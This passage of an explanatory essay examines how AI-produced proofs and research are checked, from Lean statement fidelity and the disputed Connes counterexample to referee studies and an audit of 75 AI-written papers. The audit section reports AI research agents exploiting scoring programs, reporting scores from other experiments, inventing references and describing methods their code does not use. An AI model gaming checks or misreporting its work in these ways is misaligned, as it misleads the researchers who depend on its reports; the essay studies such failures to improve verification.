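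Flyspeck also deliberately reformulated the theorem it set out to prove. Density in infinite space is a limit, which is awkward to formalise, so the project proved a statement about finite containers, with an error term that becomes negligible as the containers grow. Hales was open about this, but someone still has to check informally that the finite version implies the usual one.

Custom definitions, such as the 218 in OpenAI's files, can also cause a mismatch. Kallel and El Louadi treat encodings of computation as a separate kind of mismatch. For example, one of the August results is that the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target, is hard to solve. The formal statement of this result uses its own definitions of Turing machines and of NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the result means what it appears to mean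 only if those definitions are right.

A formal statement can also cover fewer cases than it should. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes to avoid paradoxes. Kallel and El Louadi noticed that OpenAI's definition of property (T), one of the conditions in Connes's conjecture, tests a group only on spaces in the group's own universe. They leave open whether this matters. It probably doesn't for the countable groups in the conjecture, because a standard argument shows that relatively small spaces are enough to test them, and the lowest universe contains copies of all those spaces.

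Their last kind is more doubtful. In it, the statement includes the right condition and the proof shows that the constructed object satisfies that condition, but it is unclear how the object relates to the one the author had in mind. They believe that an auditor can't rule this out by reading the statement alone, and they place the dispute over Connes's conjecture in this category. But if the theorem only asserts that some object with certain properties exists, any object with those properties will do. A mismatch with the object in the paper is then a failure of argument fidelity and doesn't affect the theorem.

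Kallel and El Louadi also argue that comparing the statements cannot be fully automated and must end with a human judgement. To prove that a formal statement S matches an informal question Q, a computer would need a formal version of Q, called S′. It could then prove that S and S′ are equivalent, but someone would still have to judge whether S′ matches Q, which is the original problem again.

Because of the regress, the last step can't be a formal proof. Whether only a human can take that step is a separate question about how well AI systems read mathematics. Formal comparisons are still useful. If two people formalise the same question independently and Lean proves their versions equivalent, both are wrong only if they made equivalent mistakes. A shared definition also needs to be judged only once, and every theorem that uses it can then rely on that judgement.

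### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

When Kallel and El Louadi were writing at the end of August 2026, the counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture had been in dispute for four weeks. Every countable group has an associated algebra of operators, called its von Neumann algebra, and quite different groups can have the same one. Alain Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that a group with two properties never shares its algebra with a different group. The first is property (T), a strong form of rigidity. The second, called ICC (infinite conjugacy classes), is that every element x except the identity has infinitely many conjugates gxg⁻¹.

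OpenAI's counterexample uses the difference between adding binary numbers with and without carrying. For example, the numbers 0 to 3 can be written with two binary digits. With carrying, and counting 4 as 0 again, 1 + 1 = 2. Without carrying, 1 + 1 = 0. The two kinds of addition give different groups, because without carrying, every number added to itself gives 0. But any two commutative groups with four elements have the same von Neumann algebra. These small groups are not ICC. OpenAI's model combined infinite versions of them with another group, which was supposed to give the resulting groups both special properties while keeping their algebras the same.

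The next day, J. L. Nielsen published a critique, as 梦晨 (2026) reported in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*. Nielsen had traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and argued that one of the groups had neither property. Nielsen thought the lemmas about conjugates applied to a transformed version of the group and missed some elements of the original. Nielsen suggested that the code might define property (T) wrongly, that the proof might cover only part of the group, or that the group in the code might not be the one OpenAI had described.

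Only the first of these could undermine the formal theorem. The kernel would have rejected a proof that covered only part of the group. If the code uses a different group from the written description, the description is wrong, but the group in the code is still a counterexample. Kallel and El Louadi found that the statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. The objection about conjugates therefore fails against the theorem, unless the kernel has a bug. The remaining definitions in the 223-line statement, including that of property (T), still had to be checked.

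Nielsen had also written the objections in Lean, and that code compiled too. Lean can't prove that the same group both has and lacks a property unless its kernel is unsound, so barring that, Nielsen's code must be about different objects or use different definitions. Whoever cites the code has to show that it describes OpenAI's groups. A critique in Lean has to be checked against its informal claim, just like the result it disputes.

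The argument then moved away from the mathematics. Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique and that others found an apparent error in its group theory. People also noticed that Nielsen's institution seemed to exist only as a website and that the text looked machine-generated. Some asked language models which side was right. On 13 September the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) linked to version 17 of the critique, whose abstract still described the conjecture as open.

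The conjecture is false. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives a different counterexample from OpenAI's. Zhou found it mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary proof by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's construction keeps one group fixed and changes the kind of addition in the other, while Zhou's keeps both fixed and changes how one acts on the other. Zhou checked the whole argument personally and used Lean for selected parts. Zhou also explains why OpenAI's construction works and describes the resulting groups as ICC with property (T). MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, now lists the conjecture as disproved.

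Zhou's paper would refute the conjecture even if OpenAI's Lean statement turned out to be faulty. The two results aren't completely independent, because they share a general principle and both came from OpenAI's models. But the principle is standard, specialists can check it in a few lines, and Zhou's proof is short enough to read. Neither counterexample settles the narrower version of the conjecture that many specialists had come to regard as the better question, which is about a class of groups called higher-rank lattices.

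### Vetting statements before anyone has a proof

A formal statement is much easier to trust if experts reviewed it before anyone had a proof, as they did with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the version David Loeffler first announced did not exclude s = 1, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that the value Lean assigns to the zeta function there could cause trouble. If that value had been 0, s = 1 would have been a zero with real part 1 instead of 1/2, and the formal statement would have been false whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true.

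The value is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. The first version was therefore correct by luck. The current one excludes s = 1 anyway, and Lean can prove that the two versions are equivalent. Artificial Wasteland tested the other exclusion in the same way. Without the clause about trivial zeros, s = −2 is a counterexample.

This work was already done when Alpöge's proof came out, and a reader could check what all five of its theorems claim by reading about twenty lines. Mathlib defines Dirichlet L-functions, but the statements about them were newer, since Alpöge's release contained its own versions. Two of the statements cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. If someone had typed ≤ instead of < at the lower end, those statements would have been false, because some L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0, and no one could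 have proved them, as with Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The meaning of even a vetted statement depends on the version of the library it uses. The shorter proof that appeared five days later states the theorems in the same words but uses a different version of Mathlib. Sutherland compared the two versions and found that some lower-level definitions had changed but the top-level ones had not. He noted that nobody had formally proved the versions equivalent. An unintended change in meaning seems very unlikely here, but a record of what Lean checked should include the Mathlib version as well as the statement.

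Fukui argues that choosing the formal statement has become "the real review" for problems that can be stated formally. Lean's public benchmark, lean-eval, already works this way. People propose problems and reviewers examine the formal statements before AI systems try to prove them, and Comparator checks the solutions. According to Lean's description, the problems should mostly use definitions already in Mathlib, with perhaps a page of additions. Most of the problems have known solutions, so the benchmark is mainly a model for how to handle open ones. It doesn't help with a theorem that nobody thought to state until an AI system proved it.

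Some well-known problems also need far more than a page to state formally. Buzzard reports that a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The AI company Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 groups outside the regular families.

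Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom proved it. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a list, and the proof is good evidence that the definitions don't leave any of these groups out. If a bad definition had omitted the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the statement would have been false and no proof would have compiled. But if a definition were too loose and let extra groups onto the list, the statement would still be true and easier to prove, and only someone who read the definitions would notice the mistake.

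## What does an expert referee do that a proof checker does not?

Fukui separates five judgements that an editor wants from a referee: whether the argument is correct, whether the paper proves what it claims to prove, whether the result matters, whether other people can understand and use it, and, since publication affects careers, who gets the credit. A proof checker's kernel covers the first and part of the second.

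A kernel does the first job "completely", as Fukui writes, but only for the formal proof. A referee reads the written proof, which may differ from the formal one, as it does in places in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. On the second job, the kernel establishes only which formal statement has a proof. It contributes nothing to the other three, and accepts any valid formal proof, whether of an old exam question or of the Riemann hypothesis.

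| Job | What a referee asks | What a kernel contributes | How it went for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the argument have gaps? | A verdict on the formal proof only | Several kernels accepted it within about a day |
| Fidelity | Does the paper prove what it claims? | The exact formal statement that has a proof | Experts had vetted the statement beforehand |
| Significance | Is the result new and worth having? | Nothing | Nobody needed to ask |
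| Understanding | Can others follow the argument and use it? | Nothing | Mathematicians are still working on it |
| Credit | Who deserves recognition? | Nothing | Unsettled, since Alpöge credits Claude with a decisive choice |

A referee who works through a proof line by line also finds out whether the theorem makes sense, because nobody can follow the argument without understanding the objects in it. Kallel and El Louadi point out that mechanical certification removes this reading, so nobody checks the statement unless someone takes that on as a separate task.

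### How many errors do referees find?

Most of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have planted errors in papers and counted how many the reviewers found. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the BMJ, a leading medical journal, was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. Of the 221 who replied, 16% found no errors, and the median reviewer found two. Nobody found more than five, as *The Peer Review Process*, a review of research on refereeing, also reports. The trial tested ways of improving reviews, but hiding the authors' names from the reviewers didn't help.

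In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none, and tested them with three papers that each had nine major errors and five minor ones. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and on average they found only about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors. Training doesn't seem to change this much. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, summarised ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors. In another experiment, which *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites, 68% of reviewers failed to notice that a made-up paper's conclusions did not follow from its results.

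Journals normally use more than one referee, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose each referee has a one in three chance of finding any given error, roughly the best average in the Schroter trial. If three referees work independently and all errors are equally hard to find, the chance that at least one referee finds a given error is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. But suppose each referee has a 60% chance of finding an easy error and about a 7% chance of finding a hard one, and half the errors are of each kind. The average is still one in three, but three referees now find only about 56% of the errors, and fewer than a fifth of the hard ones. The First Proof referees found that AI systems tend to gloss over the most difficult steps, so the errors in AI-generated proofs may well be hard to find.

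These experiments probably understate what a careful referee can do. A reviewer who has found two serious errors in a paper may see no reason to look for a third, and a medical reviewer usually spends far less time on a paper than a mathematician spends on a long proof. For mathematics, the evidence is mostly interviews and testimony. Christian Greiffenhagen interviewed editors of leading mathematics journals. According to Fukui's summary of the findings, they first ask for quick opinions on whether a result is important, while checking its correctness comes later, takes a long time and never guarantees that the result is correct. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson has written that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed.

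Errors can survive for years under these conditions. Fukui recounts that Vladimir Voevodsky found a wrong lemma in one of his own important papers years after publication. Voevodsky explained that nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail, and he spent his last years working on foundations for machine-checked mathematics. Granville (2023) writes in *Proof in the Time of Machines* that experienced researchers build on papers, books and unwritten knowledge that they "assume and hope is correct", or at least correctable.

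### Fermat, Kepler and abc

Refereeing worked very well on Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By Fukui's account, Nick Katz's questions as a referee exposed the gap, which Wiles then repaired with Richard Taylor. A proof checker would have rejected a formal version of the flawed proof, but none existed, and no proof of the theorem was completely formalized until September 2026. Katz could work from the manuscript and ask Wiles what a step meant. Fukui adds that the circumstances were exceptional, because this was the most important result in decades and the best possible experts were reading it.

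In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that consisted of some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* were reportedly "99% certain" of it, but they could not check all the computations. Avigad explains in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that Hales responded by launching an effort to produce a formal proof, with a computer checking every calculation and inference. This project, Flyspeck, ran from 2003, two years before the journal published the main paper, until August 2014.

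The referees' 99% certainty was useful because someone who has read most of a proof can estimate how likely the rest is to be correct, whereas a kernel gives no result on a theorem until it has a complete formal proof. But it is hard to know how reliable the 99% is, since it has to cover computations that the referees never checked. Flyspeck removed that doubt, though a human reader still had to notice the mismatch in the order of quantifiers.

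Referees approved a proof of the *abc* conjecture that the mathematical community has not accepted. The conjecture says roughly that if a + b = c and the three numbers have no common factor, the product of the different primes that divide them is rarely much smaller than c. (In 1 + 8 = 9 the primes are 2 and 3, and their product is only 6, but such examples are unusual.) Shinichi Mochizuki posted four long papers claiming a proof in 2012. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap at Corollary 3.12 that they thought no small modification could repair. Mochizuki rejected their reading. A journal of his own institute published the papers in 2021. He is its chief editor, but a special committee that excluded him made the decision to publish.

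The dispute over Mochizuki's argument is about whether one corollary follows from what comes before it, which a proof checker can determine. But Fukui reports that nobody has formalised the argument. To do so, someone would have to understand the disputed step well enough to write it out in full, and critics doubt that anyone can. A successful formal proof would end the dispute, but if an attempt failed, Mochizuki's supporters could say that whoever formalised it had misunderstood the theory.

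### The referee who forecast a mistake

The journal returned Fukui's own paper on magic squares more quickly, without a full review. A reviewer wrote that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake, and that few number theorists would agree to search a long paper for it. The reviewer advised Fukui to formalise the argument in Lean, with the help of AI coding agents, before submitting it anywhere.

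The reviewer used the outcomes of earlier attempts to estimate how likely the claim was to be true, without looking for new evidence in the argument. This forecast was right, but only the work in Lean showed where the proof stopped.

Fukui's argument used induction on the number of different primes that divide the entries of the square and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Lean accepted the cases with up to two such primes, but the step to more primes failed. The manuscript needed the values of certain formulas never to be square numbers, but it relied on the formulas not being squares of other formulas, which does not guarantee this. For example, the polynomial t² + 1 is not the square of another polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

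Lean accepted a proof that the theorem holds if the missing claim does, but Fukui then had to find where the sixty-page manuscript had relied on that claim without proving it. The result is more useful than a rejection letter, because the next person can start from a single stated hypothesis. But the editor could not have used the kernel to judge, before anyone had done months of work, that the paper was a poor use of an expert's time. The weakness of such judgements is that a correct proof by an unknown author looks much the same without a close reading. The reviewer's advice to formalise the argument allowed for that, since a correct argument would have produced a checked proof.

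### How nine mathematicians handled the unit distance proof

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances in the plane, and the result received nearly ideal refereeing. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if you choose a distance that occurs in many directions and rescale the grid to make that distance 1. For example, each point deep inside a grid has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². With better-chosen distances, Erdős obtained about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. This exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

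The grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. OpenAI's model replaced this number system with a sequence of larger and larger ones and got at least n^(1 + ε) pairs for a fixed ε greater than 0. The mathematicians who later rewrote the proof give a version in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed positive ε, however small, refutes the conjecture.

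OpenAI first asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to check the proof, and he was soon convinced that it was correct. Litt and eight other mathematicians then rewrote it, and their version, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), came out on the day OpenAI announced the result. It gives a complete proof in a few pages, followed by a comment from each author. The model's argument was valid but harder than necessary. For instance, it used several prime numbers with a special property, and Will Sawin saw after reading it that one was enough.

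In the comments, different people do the other jobs of a referee. Timothy Gowers lacked the background to assess the proof in detail, but wrote that if a human had submitted it to the *Annals* and the editors had wanted a quick opinion, the answer would have been to accept it. He was judging significance without checking correctness, much as in the quick opinions in Greiffenhagen's interviews. On credit, the group traced the main ideas to earlier work that the model's paper had not properly cited. Melanie Matchett Wood observed that when a human leaves out such references, readers assume the author didn't know the earlier work, but a language model has in some sense seen all of it.

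Thomas Bloom and Sawin both addressed questions that a proof checker's verdict would not have covered. Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything about the problem. He gave a qualified yes, because it showed that number theory is more relevant to questions of this kind than people had suspected. But he thought some specialists would be disappointed, because the proof brought none of the new geometric tools that proving the conjecture would probably have required. Sawin tried the same idea on two related problems and found serious obstacles in both.

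The proof was also short, which Victor Wang thinks helped a great deal. If it had been a bit longer, Wang writes, people might have been less willing to take the time to check the details. Matchett Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and that mathematicians are not prepared enough for this.

Kallel and El Louadi contrast this episode with the August results, which came with Lean proofs but no named experts to read the statements. One of those results was still in dispute four weeks later. They argue that free machine checking makes expert judgement scarcer, but their two cases can't quite establish that. In May, OpenAI had recruited readers in advance for a single famous problem with a short solution. It could have done the same for the counterexample to Connes's conjecture, with or without a Lean proof. So the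 comparison is better evidence for recruiting readers than against certification.

### Is an unread proof worth having?

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process in which they read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. In their view, formal verifications never go through this process because they are too long and tedious for anyone to read. DeMillo and Lipton have now applied the argument to OpenAI's October release, which they call "industrial pollution" of mathematics.

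One objection in *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) concerns definitions. Euler's formula says that a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. Mathematicians accepted it in the eighteenth century, but it fails for a picture frame, where the total is 0, and for a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, where it is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. They needed another hundred years of counterexamples and debate to settle on a definition of the solids for which the formula is true. Settling on a definition is a good example of something a proof checker's kernel can't do. But human readers accepted the formula with the loose definition, and a kernel could not have accepted a proof of it, because the statement was false.

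DeMillo and Lipton also object that a proof checker is itself software that somebody has to trust. The bugs of summer 2026 showed that this concern is real. But DeMillo and Lipton overstate it when they blame "shared architectural blind spots" for the failure of two kernels on the false Collatz disproof, since the kernels had unrelated bugs. More checkers have also been written since then. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 for Lean, including the verified one that accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner, who created that checker, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly told to. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure for truly interesting theorems. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had already contradicted this in September, and the Riemann proof soon did too.

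DeMillo and Lipton's remaining objection is harder to answer. Even if the definitions are right and the checker is flawless, a proof that nobody can read conveys only one bit of information, "verified", and they ask what use that is. They think the value of a proof lies in techniques and ideas that other people can apply elsewhere. *Epistemic Value of Proof*, a philosophy paper, similarly argues that correctness is not the ultimate goal of proof, because if it were, an automated system that guaranteed correctness would be the ideal mathematician.

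A proof checker's one-bit verdict can still be valuable if other results depend on it. Guy Robin showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ × n × log log n, where e^γ is about 1.781. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, just under the limit of about 39,878. Fukui reports that Sutherland linked Alpöge's theorem to this inequality using a separate formal proof that the two are equivalent. Anyone may now use the inequality for all n above 5,040 without understanding any of the 17 million lines. Someone who needs a theorem that assumes the Riemann hypothesis can also drop that assumption, even if, as DeMillo and Lipton reply to arguments of this kind, nobody systematically goes through mathematics removing the phrase "if the Riemann hypothesis is true".

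A mathematician who wants to prove something similar needs to know why the argument works, and a proof checker's certificate doesn't show that. DeMillo and Lipton propose that AI companies send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to present one result and answer questions from the floor. This would be an excellent test of whether anyone at the company understands the result, but a poor test of whether it is true, because a good speaker can defend a false theorem.

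### Whose word is it?

On the day of the release, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that nobody could claim to be responsible for the Riemann proof, or even to understand it. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that no mathematician could "confirm with full certainty" that the proof was correct. Mathematicians usually accept less than full certainty. The original classification of the finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read all of it. By the day after the release, the evidence for the Riemann proof was arguably better than the evidence for that classification.

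The complaint about responsibility is more persuasive. Someone who writes an ordinary paper can say which hypotheses matter, whether the method extends to another problem and what to do if a lemma fails. Alpöge admitted to not having mastered the mathematics around the proof. Because of the kernels, nobody had to vouch for the theorem, but nobody could yet answer those questions.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede connect understanding to the reason people believe a theorem. Mathematicians have historically been able to grasp proofs and share them with one another. A reader who works through a proof has a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on anybody's word. A formal proof of several million lines gives no human reader that kind of reason, even if it is valid. De Toffoli and Duede know that mathematicians often rely on results from outside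 their expertise without checking them, but they care that somebody could, in principle, check the proof on their own.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman makes a similar point about his own beliefs. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he considers this "basically an appeal to authority", because he has not convinced himself that they are true. He illustrates what is missing with an example from the mathematician David Bessis. If you try to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three different points, you fail, and you see why it can cross at no more than two. If you only read that Lean had accepted the theorem, you would be just as confident, probably more so, but you would learn nothing about circles that explains why it is true.

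Friedman is right that trusting Lean means trusting an authority, but so does trusting a journal. A referee's report is usually confidential, and another referee may disagree with it, whereas anyone with a large enough computer can run the kernels again and should get the same answer. But when a referee approves a proof, at least one person besides the author has usually understood a good part of it. On 21 November 2026, mathematicians had excellent reasons to believe the Riemann hypothesis, but apparently none of them had followed the argument.

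This also shows where the 1979 thesis of DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis needs correcting. In August, Kallel and El Louadi still agreed with them that unread proofs confer no belief. The Lean and Mathlib communities then declared "full confidence" in a proof that nobody had read. Fukui points out that a social process supported that confidence, but it consisted of people vetting the statement beforehand and rerunning the checks afterwards.

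### Explaining the Riemann proof after its certification

The natural reply to the critics is that we can establish that a result is true before we understand why. The signatories of the joint certification end by looking forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas, and that work began at once.

Apart from the code, it started from little more than the aim, given in Alpöge's note, of transferring a method of Stepanov's from function fields, where the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis has long been a theorem. Alpöge had claimed that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then said on X that this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real figure at about 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it "is unnecessary in the end".

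The guess was a good one. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the compact edition of 25 November with Claude. It has roughly 113,000 lines, of which only about 76,000 are code. At 500 lines a day, one person would need about 95 years to read the original and about seven and a half months to read the compact edition. Shortening a written proof may introduce a mistake, so a referee has to read the new version. Lean's kernel made such drastic cuts safe, because the team could delete or replace anything and then check whether the five theorems still had valid proofs. But shortening a proof does not make it an explanation, and the release included the warning that "No mathematician has read it through."

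Michael Rubinstein wrote a guide for human readers that covers only the zeta function and had reached 265 pages by 22 November. In it he reduces the proof's central inequality to thirteen hypotheses, which he does not prove. Bartosz Naskręcki had AI agents go through the compact edition unit by unit, and labelled the result as not yet refereed by a human. On 24 November, Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open collaboration that any mathematician can join. One of its goals is a human-readable proof.

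These people are doing a different job from those who explained Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Perelman posted three preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted them to a journal. Mathematicians found out that the proof was right because several teams wrote long accounts that filled in the details. When those teams could not follow a step, they had to consider that it might be wrong, whereas somebody who gets stuck on the Riemann proof knows that the Lean files contain a valid way through.

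The guides can still be wrong, because the kernels have checked only the Lean code. A guide may leave out a condition or give a mistaken reason for a true step, so human referees need to judge whether it is correct and whether it explains anything. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why, and worries that mathematicians get little recognition for closing this gap, because a guide to someone else's proof doesn't count as a theorem.

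## What can be checked when the claim is empirical or conceptual?

A proof checker can settle whether a theorem follows from its axioms, but no program can do the same for whether a drug works or a new training method improves a model, because empirical claims depend on measurements as well as reasoning. People have to combine several weaker checks, each of which catches mistakes the others miss.

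### One claim, four checks

Suppose an AI agent writes a paper on recognising skin cancer in photographs. The best existing program classifies 80% of 400 test photographs correctly, and the agent reports that its new training method raises this to 84%.

The easiest check is to re-run the agent's code on the same files with the same random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices, and see whether it scores 84% again. If it does, the agent didn't invent the figure or take it from a different experiment, but the program may still not do what the paper describes.

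Re-running the original program is the narrowest kind of reproduction. In a fuller one, another researcher writes a new program from the paper's description and runs it on the same photographs with several seeds. If the new program also scores about 84%, the description is probably accurate, and the result probably doesn't depend on a lucky seed or an undocumented line of code.

Neither check reveals how many methods the agent tried. Suppose it tried 25, none better than the old program. With 400 photographs, the standard deviation of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The best of 25 independent scores is on average almost two standard deviations above the mean, so the agent could report about 84% without having improved anything. Re-running the winning program on the same photographs would give the same score every time.

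A test on withheld data exposes this kind of luck. On 400 photographs the agent never had access to, the winning program would average 80%. (Real programs tend to fail on the same photographs, so luck usually adds less than four points.) Withheld data become less useful with use, because an agent that sees its score and tries again is then using those photographs to choose its methods too.

In a replication, another team gathers new evidence, for example by photographing patients at other hospitals. Perhaps doctors at the original clinic usually laid a ruler beside any mole that worried them, and the program learned to recognise rulers. It would then do well on the withheld photographs from that clinic, which also contain rulers, but fail at a hospital where nobody uses them. Only the replication tests the claim about skin cancer that a reader probably cares about. It is also the slowest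 and most expensive of the four checks, and a failure can be hard to interpret because the new hospital may also have different cameras and patients.

### Which fields have strong checks?

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., August 2026) ranks the checks available to AI research agents in eight tiers, based on whether passing a check means the claim is true and how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right.

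| Tier | Check | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof assistant | Theorem proving | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| 2 | Tests that a computer can run | Coding | A wrong method gives the right output |
| 3 | Physical experiment or simulator | Robotic laboratories | The instruments miss the feature that matters |
| 4 | Tracing claims to sources | Literature reviews | A real source doesn't support the conclusion |
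| 5 | Stand-in measure or learned score | Agents that improve their own results | The agent raises the score without doing better work |
| 6 | Expert judgement | Joint work by people and AI | The agent's presentation misleads the expert |
| 7 | Agreement between agents, activity logs | Teams of agents | The agents agree on a mistake |
| 8 | An AI model's own opinion | AI judges | The model prefers long answers or its own style |

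Ding and colleagues conclude that much of the research by AI agents relies on checks in tiers 5 to 8, while the strongest checks are in tiers 1 to 3. They base this on their reading of the literature rather than a count of papers, and their survey deliberately concentrates on computing and machine learning. The survey also predates OpenAI's October release, which added hundreds of results in mathematics, where the strongest check is available.

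The middle of the ranking is debatable. One reason to rank source checks high is that an agent can't easily fake the existence of a cited paper. But a program that confirms that every reference exists will miss a bad argument that an expert would catch, so a check that is hard to fake isn't always good at catching errors.

One project can also fall into several tiers. Some agents search for equations that fit experimental data, and a computer can test the resulting equation on withheld measurements, which is a tier 2 check. A good fit doesn't establish an agent's further claim that the equation is a law of nature, because many other equations may fit the same measurements. Even a physical experiment may leave the main claim unsettled. In 2023, researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of new inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned whether it had identified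 them correctly.

Ding and colleagues also looked at what 24 research systems make public. Twenty (83%) release their code, but only 9 (38%) release the random seeds or activity logs needed to repeat a particular run. Nine systems, not all the same ones, report any method for checking that their findings are new. These counts come from published materials, and nobody tested whether the released code works.

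Nine of the systems use the results of one experiment to choose the next. Only one of them, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO, bases that choice on an outside check, which is a physical measurement. CAMEO is older than today's language-model agents. The classification is less certain than the counts of released code, because a second reader who reviewed ten of the systems agreed with the first on the level of autonomy for only half of them.

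### An audit of 75 AI-written papers

Agents can now write papers much faster than anyone can replicate them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. An automatic audit can at least check whether such papers match their own code and data.

At Google Cloud, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers by five research systems. Each system worked on five problems in computing, such as moving data cheaply between cloud providers, and wrote three papers on each. All five used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the differences come mainly from how their developers had organised the work. The audit consisted of four checks:

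- **Scores.** The auditors re-ran the submitted code and compared the result with the score in the paper, allowing for random variation.
- **Rules.** AI judges looked for code that exploited the scoring program instead of solving the problem.
- **References.** A program searched for every cited work in several academic databases.
- **Methods.** AI judges compared the methods section with the code and objected only if the paper described a fundamentally different algorithm.

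People confirmed everything that the first three checks flagged, but they confirmed only a sample of the judgements about methods.

| System | Score matched | Broke the rules | Invented references | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 (9.5%) | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 (20.9%) | 5 of 15 |
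| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 (1.5%) | 3 of 15 |

The score check covers only 12 papers per system because the scores on one problem depend on the speed of the computer.

Some of the failures would badly mislead a reader. One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted code scores 22.79. The higher number came from a different experiment in the same project. A DeepScientist paper treated a cost as something to maximise, which made the worst result look like the best. AutoResearchClaw writes its code and papers in separate stages, and the agent that writes the paper never sees how the program works. That agent made up names for algorithms and described methods the program didn't use.

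Other failures had more innocent causes. Several of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed when the auditors ran them because helper files were missing. Its three "invented" references were all the same entry, a real paper under the wrong title, and the error came from a list people had compiled by hand. AI Scientist-v2's developers designed it for training neural networks, and Meng and colleagues attribute most of its rule violations to the difficulty of adapting it to these problems. They advise against comparing it with the other systems on rule-following or methods.

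The auditors also built ScientistOne, the system that did best. It retrieves every reference from a database and, before finishing a paper, checks each claim against the recorded evidence, much as the audit does afterwards. It should therefore do well on this audit, and its scores don't show how it would do on checks its developers hadn't planned for. Its lead over the best competitor on each check is also small, though it was the only system to do well on all four. DeepScientist matched 11 of 12 scores, AI-Researcher matched 12 of 15 methods, and AI Scientist-v2 invented no references either.

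ScientistOne's one mismatched paper claimed to use a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but its code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's summary of the work for general readers, gives "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of what the competing systems claimed. The competitors may have used the phrase too, but the example in the original paper comes from ScientistOne. A reader of the summary would have to check the original paper to find this out.

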